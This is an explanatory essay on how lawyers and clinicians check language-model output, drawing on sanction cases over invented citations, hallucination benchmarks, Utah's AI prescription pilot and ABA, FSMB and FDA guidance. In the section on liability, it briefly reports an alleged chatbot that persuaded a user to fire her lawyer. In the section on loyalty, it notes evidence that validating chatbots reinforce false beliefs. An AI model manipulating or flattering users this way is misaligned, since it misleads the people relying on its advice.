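# Who interprets the output and makes the final decision when language models assist legal and clinical advice

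## What does it mean to have a professional in the loop?

Lawyers and clinicians now do much of the work behind their advice with large language models ("models" for short). These are AI systems that produce text in reply to text, and ChatGPT is the best known. Lawyers use models to find cases, draft letters and summarise documents. Clinicians use them to summarise research, write up visits and suggest diagnoses. Some of the output is wrong. False or invented information presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist, is usually called a hallucination.

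The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review, approve or decide before the system's output takes effect. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term more loosely, as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and cite a count of more than forty US government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. They also point out that lawmakers want different things from this person, who may be there to catch errors or to give the public somebody to hold accountable. The purpose matters in practice because a person who is there only to be held accountable doesn't need time to check the output.

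AI use is common in both professions. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers all kinds of AI, and much of the use is only indirectly related to decisions about patients. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that, of nearly 1,700 respondents, 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise charts, and only 17% for help with diagnosis.

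The closest figure for lawyers is 83%, from Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), a survey of more than 700. Other figures vary widely. The State Bar of Texas (2026) found that 62% of its attorneys use AI, about double the 30% of 2024, while *Scaling up*, a report from LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, found 94% adoption among 543 UK legal professionals. Some of this variation probably comes from what each survey counts as use. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reports that 54% of 409 Canadian lawyers used AI daily or regularly for specific tasks, 30% had access but rarely used it, and 16% did not use it at all. Adoption in that survey is therefore 84% if rare users are included and 54% if they are not. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) gives a better measure of habitual use, finding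 that 47% of US law-firm attorneys use AI three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier.

### The steps of advice

None of these surveys shows how much of the advice comes from the model. To see that, it helps to split advice into steps: gathering facts, producing options, interpreting the options for this person, deciding, communicating the decision, and following up. Two invented cases illustrate these steps.

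A New York lawyer has a client who fell on the broken steps of a building. The lawyer asks a model how long the client has to sue, but doesn't mention who owns the building. The model's answer is three years, the ordinary New York limit for personal injury. But the city owns the building, and a claim against the city requires a formal notice within 90 days of the accident.

A clinician is treating a urinary infection in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The clinician asks a model whether it is safe to add trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The model replies that the two drugs have no important interaction and cites a guideline that does not exist. In fact, the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect enough to cause serious bleeding.

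| Step | The filing deadline | The drug interaction | What a model can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering facts | Date of the fall, injuries, owner of the building | Symptoms, allergies, current medicines | Interview the person; summarise the file or chart |
| Producing options | Time limits that might apply | Antibiotics that would treat the infection | Search, list and compare |
| Interpreting | The city is the owner, so 90 days | The patient takes warfarin, so there is a bleeding risk | Apply a general rule to the facts in the prompt |
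| Deciding | Serve the notice now | Choose another antibiotic, or monitor the blood closely | Recommend, or act if its software allows |
| Communicating | Explain to the client what is due and why | Explain what to take and which symptoms to report | Draft the letter or message |
| Following up | Confirm receipt; record the date for the lawsuit | Check that the infection has cleared | Send reminders; ask about symptoms |

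The clinician's model hallucinated, and anyone who looks for the guideline will find that out. The lawyer's problem is harder to spot because the three-year rule is real and appears in the statute word for word. The mistake is in the interpretation. Somebody has to notice that the general rule does not fit this client, and the fact that would have revealed this never came up in the conversation.

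Professional rules protect the final decision more closely than any other step, but a professional can make that decision and still lose much of the control. If a model summarises a patient's chart and leaves out the warfarin, the clinician who then picks an antibiotic chooses freely but with incomplete information. The same problem arises when a model's list of options omits the right one. In many cases the professional also decides only what to recommend, because a client decides whether to settle a lawsuit and a competent adult patient can refuse a treatment.

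Doctors also now use models in the later steps. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages. *Editing with AI* (2025), a study of doctors who edited model-written answers to patients' questions, found that the drafts were often accurate and complete, with occasional errors, omissions and advice too generic to be useful. It recommends that doctors verify every such answer but says this will be hard to keep up at scale.

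### Three arrangements

Who talks to whom matters as much as which step the model performs. The two invented cases are examples of consultation, in which the client or patient speaks to a professional, who types a question to the model and decides whether to pass on its answer. The advantage of consultation is that the professional has met the client or patient and can ask them another question, but the model receives only what the professional thought to type.

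In a second arrangement, sign-off, the model deals directly with the client or patient and a professional approves the result. Utah has been running a live trial since January 2026, having waived some of its laws so that Doctronic's chatbot could renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the drug; otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for the company's telehealth service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request during the opening phase.

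The doctor formally makes the decision, but by then the model has already gathered the facts, applied the criteria and written the recommendation. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes Pavelle, a company executive, as saying that doctors are in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work." Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, which means they would not have approved about one in eleven as it stood. The agreement rate comes from a small sample and from the company's own physicians, and Utah's AI office says the reported disagreements carried at most minor-to-moderate risk.

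The review is temporary. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes it as covering the first 250 patients, and in July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals. A doctor who then monitored only the overall results would be "on the loop" rather than in it. In March, eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the program. Their chair, a family physician speaking for himself, told Perrone that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. A doctor who approves a renewal from the chatbot's summary may be no better able than the chatbot to learn of such changes. Utah has continued the program. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots with three more companies by October, and two large health systems had signed on.

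In the remaining arrangement, a person asks a chatbot and acts on the answer without involving a professional. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health policy organisation, found that 32% of adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Among them, 42% of those who asked about physical health and 58% of those who asked about mental health did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional. About one user in five gave the cost of care as a major reason for turning to a chatbot. For these people, the realistic alternative may be no advice, so comparing the chatbot with a careful doctor is less relevant.

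In law, people seem less likely to rely on a chatbot alone. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, surveyed 3,287 people for *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the last two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it, and only 6% of those users had relied on the chatbot alone. However, chatbot users were less likely than other people to have asked a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Some had a solicitor and used the chatbot to check up on them. One participant pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in normal language.

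The arrangements therefore overlap. In a survey with Gallup, West Health (2026) found that more than half of recent users of AI for health questions turn to it before or after seeing a doctor. A clinician who never uses a chatbot may still spend the appointment discussing an answer the patient got from one, without having seen the prompt.

### What "responsible" can mean

Professional policy tends to hold that the human is responsible. In June 2026, for example, the AMA's delegates adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). But "responsible" can mean at least three things here: having the task of checking the output, having the authority to decide what happens, and being liable for harm if the decision is wrong.

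*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes similar distinctions, taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. It separates causal responsibility (being a cause of the outcome), role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a job), legal liability and moral responsibility. Checking belongs under role-responsibility. Authority is not a separate category in the paper, but it needs to be one here because a licence grants authority and sign-off is meant to preserve it.

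In a hospital, these jobs can easily fall to three parties. A pharmacist checks the drug interaction, a doctor decides on the prescription, and the hospital pays the compensation, because an employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if it made no mistake itself. In a law firm, a junior lawyer looks up the filing deadline, a partner decides when to file, and the firm or its insurer pays. Professions have long worked like this, and it is fine as long as everybody knows who has which job. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, lists the ways a role can fail: nobody assigned it, two people both had it, or nobody told the person who was supposed to do it. If a partner assumes that the junior checked the model's answer, while the junior assumes that the partner will, then either nobody was assigned the check or nobody told the person who was, depending on the firm's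 policy.

Porter and colleagues worry more about the opposite failure, where one person bears all the responsibility. They describe the clinician as a possible "liability sink". Developers design the system and a hospital buys it and sets the pace of work, but the clinician at the end of the chain is the easiest to sue. Porter and colleagues judge whether a role is fair partly by whether the person has enough time and support to perform it. A doctor who has to approve forty drafts in an hour cannot properly check them. The doctor then has only nominal authority over the decision but may still be fully liable for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions when they should be rejected, weakens that authority further.

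When no professional is involved, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the advice. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on chatbots as personal counsellors, observes that international policy insists on human responsibility, although no single human controls what the model tells a given user. Litigants have begun to test this issue in court. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI for the unauthorised practice of law, alleging that its chatbot persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

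### What a licence adds

That lawsuit makes sense only because the law treats some advice as special. Anyone may explain what warfarin is, but prescribing it, or telling a client for a fee which deadline applies to their claim, generally requires a licence, which brings duties that an ordinary adviser does not have.

Having a professional in the loop partly means having someone whose competence has been tested. Professionals train for years and pass exams to get a licence, and a regulator can take it away. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he does not object to AI prescribing in itself, but he thinks Utah should have required data on renewals before the launch, much as a medical board requires proof of competence from a new doctor.

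Professionals also have a duty of confidentiality. People tell lawyers and doctors things they would otherwise keep private, and the advice depends on what they disclose. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who use AI for health information said they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results. A chatbot company may make promises in its privacy terms, but it does not take on a doctor's professional duty by answering a question.

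Loyalty is less obvious and perhaps harder to reproduce. A lawyer must avoid conflicts of interest and serve the client's interests within the law, which includes telling the client when the case is weak. JUSTICE describes a participant who laid out a possible medical negligence claim and asked the chatbot whether it agreed. JUSTICE also notes evidence that training a chatbot to be friendly and validating makes it more likely to reinforce a false belief. A pleasing answer could have cost that participant a good deal of money.

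Finally, the professional cannot delegate the duty to answer for the advice. A lawyer can hand research to a junior, and a doctor can ask a pharmacist to review a patient's medicines, but the lawyer or doctor remains answerable to the client or patient. Delegating to a human does bring in a second person with duties. The pharmacist can lose their licence, and may phone to ask whether the doctor meant to combine two drugs. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. A clinician who puts the warfarin question to a model instead of a pharmacist gets a faster answer, but one fewer person has a duty to get it right.

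## What must a lawyer check before using a model's output?

A model has no professional duties, so the lawyer who uses it has to answer for its work. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, explained what this involves in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which applies the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, because state courts and state bars regulate lawyers, but the states base their conduct rules on the Model Rules and tend to take the ABA's reading of them seriously.

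### Formal Opinion 512

Most of the guidance on checking comes under the duty of competence. A lawyer needs a reasonable and current understanding of what a particular tool can and can't do, but doesn't need to be an expert in AI. The lawyer must also check the output, and how much depends on the tool and the task. Brainstorming needs relatively little checking, especially with a tool the lawyer knows well. But a lawyer may not rely on a model alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim, because those tasks require the lawyer's own judgment.

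In an intermediate example, the opinion says that a lawyer who uses a model to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all, provided the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set by hand and found the summaries accurate. This is sensible, but a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. If a lawyer checks 50 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 60 bad summaries in a set of 1,000 contracts. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much one missed clause would harm the client.

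The duty of candour to the court requires a lawyer to review all of the model's citations and analysis before filing, and to correct any false statement of law or fact. The lawyer must also check whether the draft leaves out a controlling decision that goes against the client. Checking every citation won't reveal that omission, so the lawyer needs to know the area of law or do some independent research.

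To protect confidentiality, a lawyer must assess who else might see a client's information before entering it into a model. If the tool learns from what its users enter, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. (Whether an opponent could later obtain the conversation is a separate question, about privilege.) *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform, against department policy. Two of the documents were under a court's protective order, and some records contained employees' medical information.

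ABA Formal Opinion 512 doesn't require lawyers to tell clients about every use of AI. They must tell a client who asks, or when the output will influence a significant decision, such as when a model's prediction is used in deciding whether to settle. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend working, including time spent checking the output. If entering the facts takes fifteen minutes, the lawyer can bill for those fifteen minutes and the review, but not for the hours that drafting used to take. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* praises the opinion for accepting that lawyers may use AI but criticizes its treatment of fees as mistaken.

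The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set a clear policy on AI and make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that people follow it.

State guidance since then has mostly agreed. In Opinion 705 (2025), the Texas ethics committee also tells lawyers to verify what a model produces and not to bill for the time it saves. Florida's court rules now require filings to include verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Judges will have to decide whether a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as "accurately cited".

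### What a signature certifies

Lawyers in US federal courts had an enforceable duty to check their filings long before language models existed. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires a lawyer to sign each filing made for a client. By presenting the filing, the lawyer certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. The lawyer certifies this "to the best of the person's knowledge", formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

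The rule requires the signer to make a reasonable inquiry, not to guarantee that the filing is right. A lawyer who reads a difficult case and misunderstands it may well have complied, but one who never opened the case has made no reasonable inquiry into it, even if the case exists. The same requirement applies whoever or whatever wrote the draft, so "the model wrote it" is not a defence.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued the airline, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee. One of his lawyers researched the law with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. That lawyer was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so a colleague signed the brief, but he did not read the cases it cited. When the airline couldn't find them, the lawyers filed what they said was the text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge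 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He held that a fake opinion is not "existing law", and he found bad faith largely because the lawyers kept defending the cases after the airline had questioned them.

How lawyers behave once someone finds the error still matters. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves), a patent case, a lawyer told the court himself that his use of AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief, and the judge decided not to sanction him. By contrast, a federal prosecutor whom Brinsa describes filed invented quotations and misstated rulings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly and intentionally breached his duty of candour.

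Some judges no longer require evidence of a cover-up to find bad faith. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi, Aycock, held that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough by itself to support such a finding. Both sides in a dispute over a lawyer's unpaid fees had cited invented cases. Unable to find some of the authorities, Aycock (2025) had ordered the lawyers in December to bring copies of specific cases they had cited. *A Pox On Everyone's House* (Embry, 2026) reports their explanations. One out-of-state lawyer said she didn't know that AI could hallucinate, though she had filed invented cases in other courts even after this court found the ones in its own case. The lawyer who drafted the other side's brief was a partner at a firm whose policy required verifying every citation.

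The judge removed all four lawyers from the case, imposed fines totaling $8,000, and barred two of the lawyers from the district for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026). The clients had to find new lawyers.

New Mexico's Supreme Court handled a more serious case in September 2026, in which a defence lawyer was appealing a client's murder conviction. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist. *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the brief attributed false testimony to three real people, some of it about the shooter's clothing,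 and misrepresented two of the court's real decisions.

A search for the cited cases would have found those two decisions and revealed no problem. The lawyer needed to compare the brief with the trial record to catch the invented witnesses, which is a routine part of an appeal. He admitted that he had checked neither the facts nor the law, and he had not told his client what was wrong with the brief. The court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000, referred him to the disciplinary board and struck all the briefs in the appeal. His client, who faces life in prison, now has a public defender and must wait for new briefs.

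### Partners, juniors and local counsel

The person who signs a filing often did not write it, so the Model Rules make supervisors responsible for reasonable oversight of other lawyers and non-lawyer staff. Opinion 512 applies the same approach to outside AI vendors. Junior lawyers also have duties. They may follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question, but they can't defer to a supervisor on whether a case exists.

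Delegating the check of a model's output gives a lawyer little protection. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a dispute over advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise a brief. When the other side reported invented citations and quotations, he pointed to a paralegal's review. The judge wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. Delaware's version of Rule 11, like the federal one, also makes the law firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. She therefore ordered the firm to explain its AI policies and training, and the lawyer to state who entered the prompts and who checked the result.

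The signer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He was leading a trial of the tool, which the firm had not approved for general use, and had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which, Brinsa notes, had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A policy may protect the firm even when it fails to stop the error. If that becomes the usual result, firms will have more reason to write policies than to check whether anyone has time to follow them.

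A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case (*pro hac vice* admission), but often needs to work with local counsel, a lawyer who belongs to that court's bar. The visiting lawyer commonly knows the client and writes the brief, and local counsel files it. According to Kearney (2026) in the Pennsylvania case *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, though, members of that court's bar swear to ensure that out-of-town counsel fully comply with its rules. Some do much less. In *Versant Funding LLC v. Teras*, the visiting lawyer researched and drafted a response with AI, and both lawyers signed it, but the local lawyer filed it without checking the citations.

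Courts disagree about how severely to punish the local lawyer for this. The Mississippi judge disqualified the local lawyers as well as the visiting ones, and 404 Media quotes her warning about the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp". A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that he found three lawyers had broken the conduct rules over invented authorities but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

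The Delaware result seems fair to the individual lawyer, who admitted the mistake and had little time, but it is less reassuring as a safeguard. A lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline has no time to read the cases and must either sign it or miss the deadline. Local counsel can work as a second check only if they get the draft earlier.

English courts reach similar results without Rule 11. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court considered two cases together, relying on lawyers' duty not to mislead the court and on its own power to regulate their conduct. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a solicitor had filed papers with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking it.

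The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. It also went further on supervision than most US decisions. Because guidance alone had not worked, the judges told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical steps, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings whether they had.

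### Real cases that do not support the claim

Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch, though they get most of the attention. Anyone with access to a legal database can search for a citation, and software can do it automatically. But that search won't show whether a real case supports the argument.

In *Leiske*, the brief cited a real Delaware decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have financial interests aligned with it. Will read the decision and found that it did not support this idea; it concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. When the other side complained about invented quotations, the plaintiffs' lawyer deleted the quotation marks but kept the false account of the law. It did not help him that the remaining cases were apparently real, as he then told the court, because he also said that they supported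 his arguments.

The problem also affects people without lawyers. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), the same judge noted that some authorities in a self-represented litigant's motion did not support the propositions he cited them for. In the second of the *Ayinde* cases, many of the genuine authorities also did not support the point or contain the words quoted from them.

Catching such an error takes legal interpretation. The reader must separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing and from arguments it described before rejecting them. The reader must also know whether a later court has overruled the decision and whether its facts differ from the client's in ways that matter. Competent lawyers can disagree about some of these questions, though probably not about *Perconti*.

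| Error | Example | What would catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case does not exist | The Mississippi briefs | Searching for the citation |
| The case is real but the quotation is not | The first *Leiske* brief | Searching the text of the decision |
| The case is real but does not support the claim | *Perconti*, as cited in *Leiske* | Reading the decision and interpreting it |
| The facts are invented | The New Mexico appeal | Comparing the brief with the trial record |
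| The rule is real but does not govern this client | The three-year deadline in the invented New York case | Knowing the client's facts and the exceptions to the rule |
| A controlling decision is missing | A draft that omits an adverse ruling | Independent research or knowledge of the field |

The last two errors might never lead to a sanction. Most legal advice goes to the client in a letter or a conversation, where Rule 11 does not apply and no opponent checks the citations. If the New York lawyer tells the client they have three years to sue, the mistake may go unnoticed until after the 90-day notice period has passed. By then the client's main remedy may be a malpractice claim.

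### How common are the errors?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions involving hallucinated material. The list had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor that analysed the data.

The tenfold rise in fifteen months doesn't show that models have become less accurate, because more people now use them, and judges and opponents know what to look for. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list also includes people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't measure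 how many lawyers were careless.

The list also doesn't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. It leaves out errors that no court noticed, and Charlotin told NPR, the US public radio network, that he suspects there are many more. Its entries are typically fake citations, perhaps because courts find invented cases more easily than misread ones, so the list probably understates the errors that take interpretation to detect.

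Tests have measured how often legal research products hallucinate. The best-known is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale. It examined products that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and gives the relevant passages to a model, which writes an answer from them. Some vendors had advertised this method as a way to avoid or eliminate hallucinations.

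The researchers wrote just over 200 questions and fixed their study plan in advance. Some questions were ordinary legal research, and others concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Some contained a false premise, such as one that asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support what it stated, so the measure includes errors like the *Perconti* one.

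Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. A third legal product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but it did not fully answer more than 60% of them. It therefore hallucinated on more than 40% of the questions it did answer.

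A lawyer's everyday error rate could be lower than these figures, because the researchers chose many questions for their difficulty and ran the tests in 2024, on models that are now several generations old. In a comparison published in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 research questions to three legal products and ChatGPT. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sourcing and presentation, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Current products may well do better. But these scores measure the average quality of answers, and a lawyer about to sign a brief needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

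A lawyer who buys a specialist tool must still check its output. In *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, a lawyer filed several fabricated citations that came from Descrybe.AI, a product built for legal research. A tool that retrieves real documents and writes from them should invent fewer cases. Its errors will be rarer, but a larger share of them will be misreadings of real cases, which take longer to find.

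### Does checking cancel the time saved?

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that if lawyers must verify everything a model produces, its net benefit is often negligible, because the more work they give it, the more they have to check by hand. Magesh and colleagues had a similar worry about the products they tested.

Suppose a model drafts a brief with twenty citations in a few minutes. If the lawyer needs ten minutes to open each case, read the relevant part and decide whether it supports the point, checking them all takes more than three hours. If half the cases are useless, the lawyer also has to replace them and may have to rebuild the argument that depended on them.

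The usual reply is that most of those three hours are not new work, because lawyers were always supposed to read the cases they cite, whether they found them through a model, a textbook or a junior. The model saves time on searching and drafting, but not on reading. On this view, a lawyer who finds that verification takes up all the time saved may not have been reading the cases before.

I accept only part of this reply if the model also supplies the interpretation. A lawyer who finds a case by reading around the subject learns much of its context along the way, but one who is given a finished argument has to reconstruct that context to judge whether the argument is sound. That may take them longer than it would take a specialist, who would recognise a misused case at once.

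How much time a model saves, after checking, depends on the task. Checking is quick when the lawyer can compare the output with a short, definite source, as with a summary of a ten-page contract or a chronology built from dated letters. It is also quick when the model only suggests arguments, because the lawyer can drop the weak ones without researching them. The model saves the least time when it writes a finished legal argument in a field unfamiliar to the lawyer, which is probably where a busy lawyer most wants help.

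## What must a clinician check before acting on a model's advice?

Most checking of a model's advice has to happen before the clinician acts, because clinicians usually have no equivalent of the opponent or judge who may look up a lawyer's bad citation. A pharmacist may query a prescription, but the patient often can't tell whether the advice behind it was sound. No single document like ABA Formal Opinion 512 explains how clinicians should do this checking. Medical regulators set the individual clinician's duties, while device regulators and some state legislatures control the software and particular uses of it.

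### Professional duties

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national association of the state boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. Its main duty is that doctors must apply their own judgment to whatever an AI tool produces, and a doctor who doesn't is in breach of professional duty. The report is not binding, but JD Supra points out that the FSMB represents 71 boards that do have the power to discipline.

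A doctor who follows a model's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so. Without one, the doctor may fall below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done) even if the patient recovers. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend that decision if the patient does badly. The doctor must also document how they used the output and be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options without the model's help. The FSMB wants doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI, and to get consent before using it in their care.

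Some of this is hard to do with a language model. The FSMB expects doctors to know about a tool's design and training data, but the companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about their training data. When nobody can trace how a system reached its recommendation, the FSMB still asks the doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how it did so and to explain why following or ignoring the recommendation meets the standard of care. The doctor can base that explanation on the medical evidence, but the interpretation will often be a guess.

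The duties may also push doctors towards agreeing with the model, because agreeing is less work on a busy day. A doctor who disagrees has to document a reason, while one who agrees only has to be prepared to give a reason if asked. The FSMB says the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the advice would not uphold the standard of care.

The AMA's June 2026 policies ask less of the individual. As Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, they mostly commit the association to lobbying and to working with developers on standards. For instance, the AMA will promote decision-support tools that give doctors enough information to judge a recommendation, which may include the sources and a grade for the strength of the evidence. The delegates also "highly recommended" training before anyone uses AI in the medical record, and want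 tools that act with some autonomy to work at the treating physician's direction. A doctor won't find much here about what to check during an appointment. But the FSMB's duties are realistic only if developers supply this kind of information, so the two sets of policies fit together. (The AMA's position on liability is a separate matter.)

In the UK, the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, applies its ordinary professional standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using it. Under its prescribing guidance, which is more useful for the warfarin case, a doctor should prescribe only with adequate knowledge of the patient's health and only if satisfied that the medicine serves the patient's needs. A doctor who doesn't know that the patient takes warfarin does not meet that standard, regardless of the model's advice. NHS England, which runs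 the health service in England, has issued guidance that clinicians should review and correct notes written by AI tools from recorded consultations before relying on them.

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

These duties assume that the clinician can check the advice. US device law makes a similar assumption in setting which software is regulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the scope of that exclusion. To be excluded, a software function must meet all four criteria below. The last column applies them to a model that answers questions about drug interactions.

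| Criterion | What it means | The drug-interaction model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Inputs | It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing | Meets it if the clinician types in the names of the drugs |
| 2. Information | It works with medical information, such as the patient's record, guidelines and published studies | Meets it if the information is reliable |
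| 3. Audience and role | It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment | Meets it for a doctor; a version for patients would not |
| 4. Independent review | It is meant to let the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it | Depends on what it shows the doctor |

The fourth criterion introduces the human in the loop. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reproduces text in which the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. Developers should also describe in plain language how they built and validated it, with enough detail about the data and study results for a clinician to judge whether it will work for their patients. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and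 flag anything missing.

Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice independently. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) is therefore a device, no matter how good its explanations are. The FDA's reasons include automation bias, since people rely more on a machine's suggestions when they have no time to consider anything else.

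Two of the FDA's examples show how much a developer has to disclose. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It gives the clinician the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and lists the warnings on each drug's label. The FDA does not treat this program as a device. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but does not supply the full reports or identify the closest studies. The FDA treats it as a device because a clinician who sees only the ranking cannot check it.

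The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. Critics of the old guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it added conditions not in the statute, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the US law firm Covington. The most important change for language models concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the third criterion, but it now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

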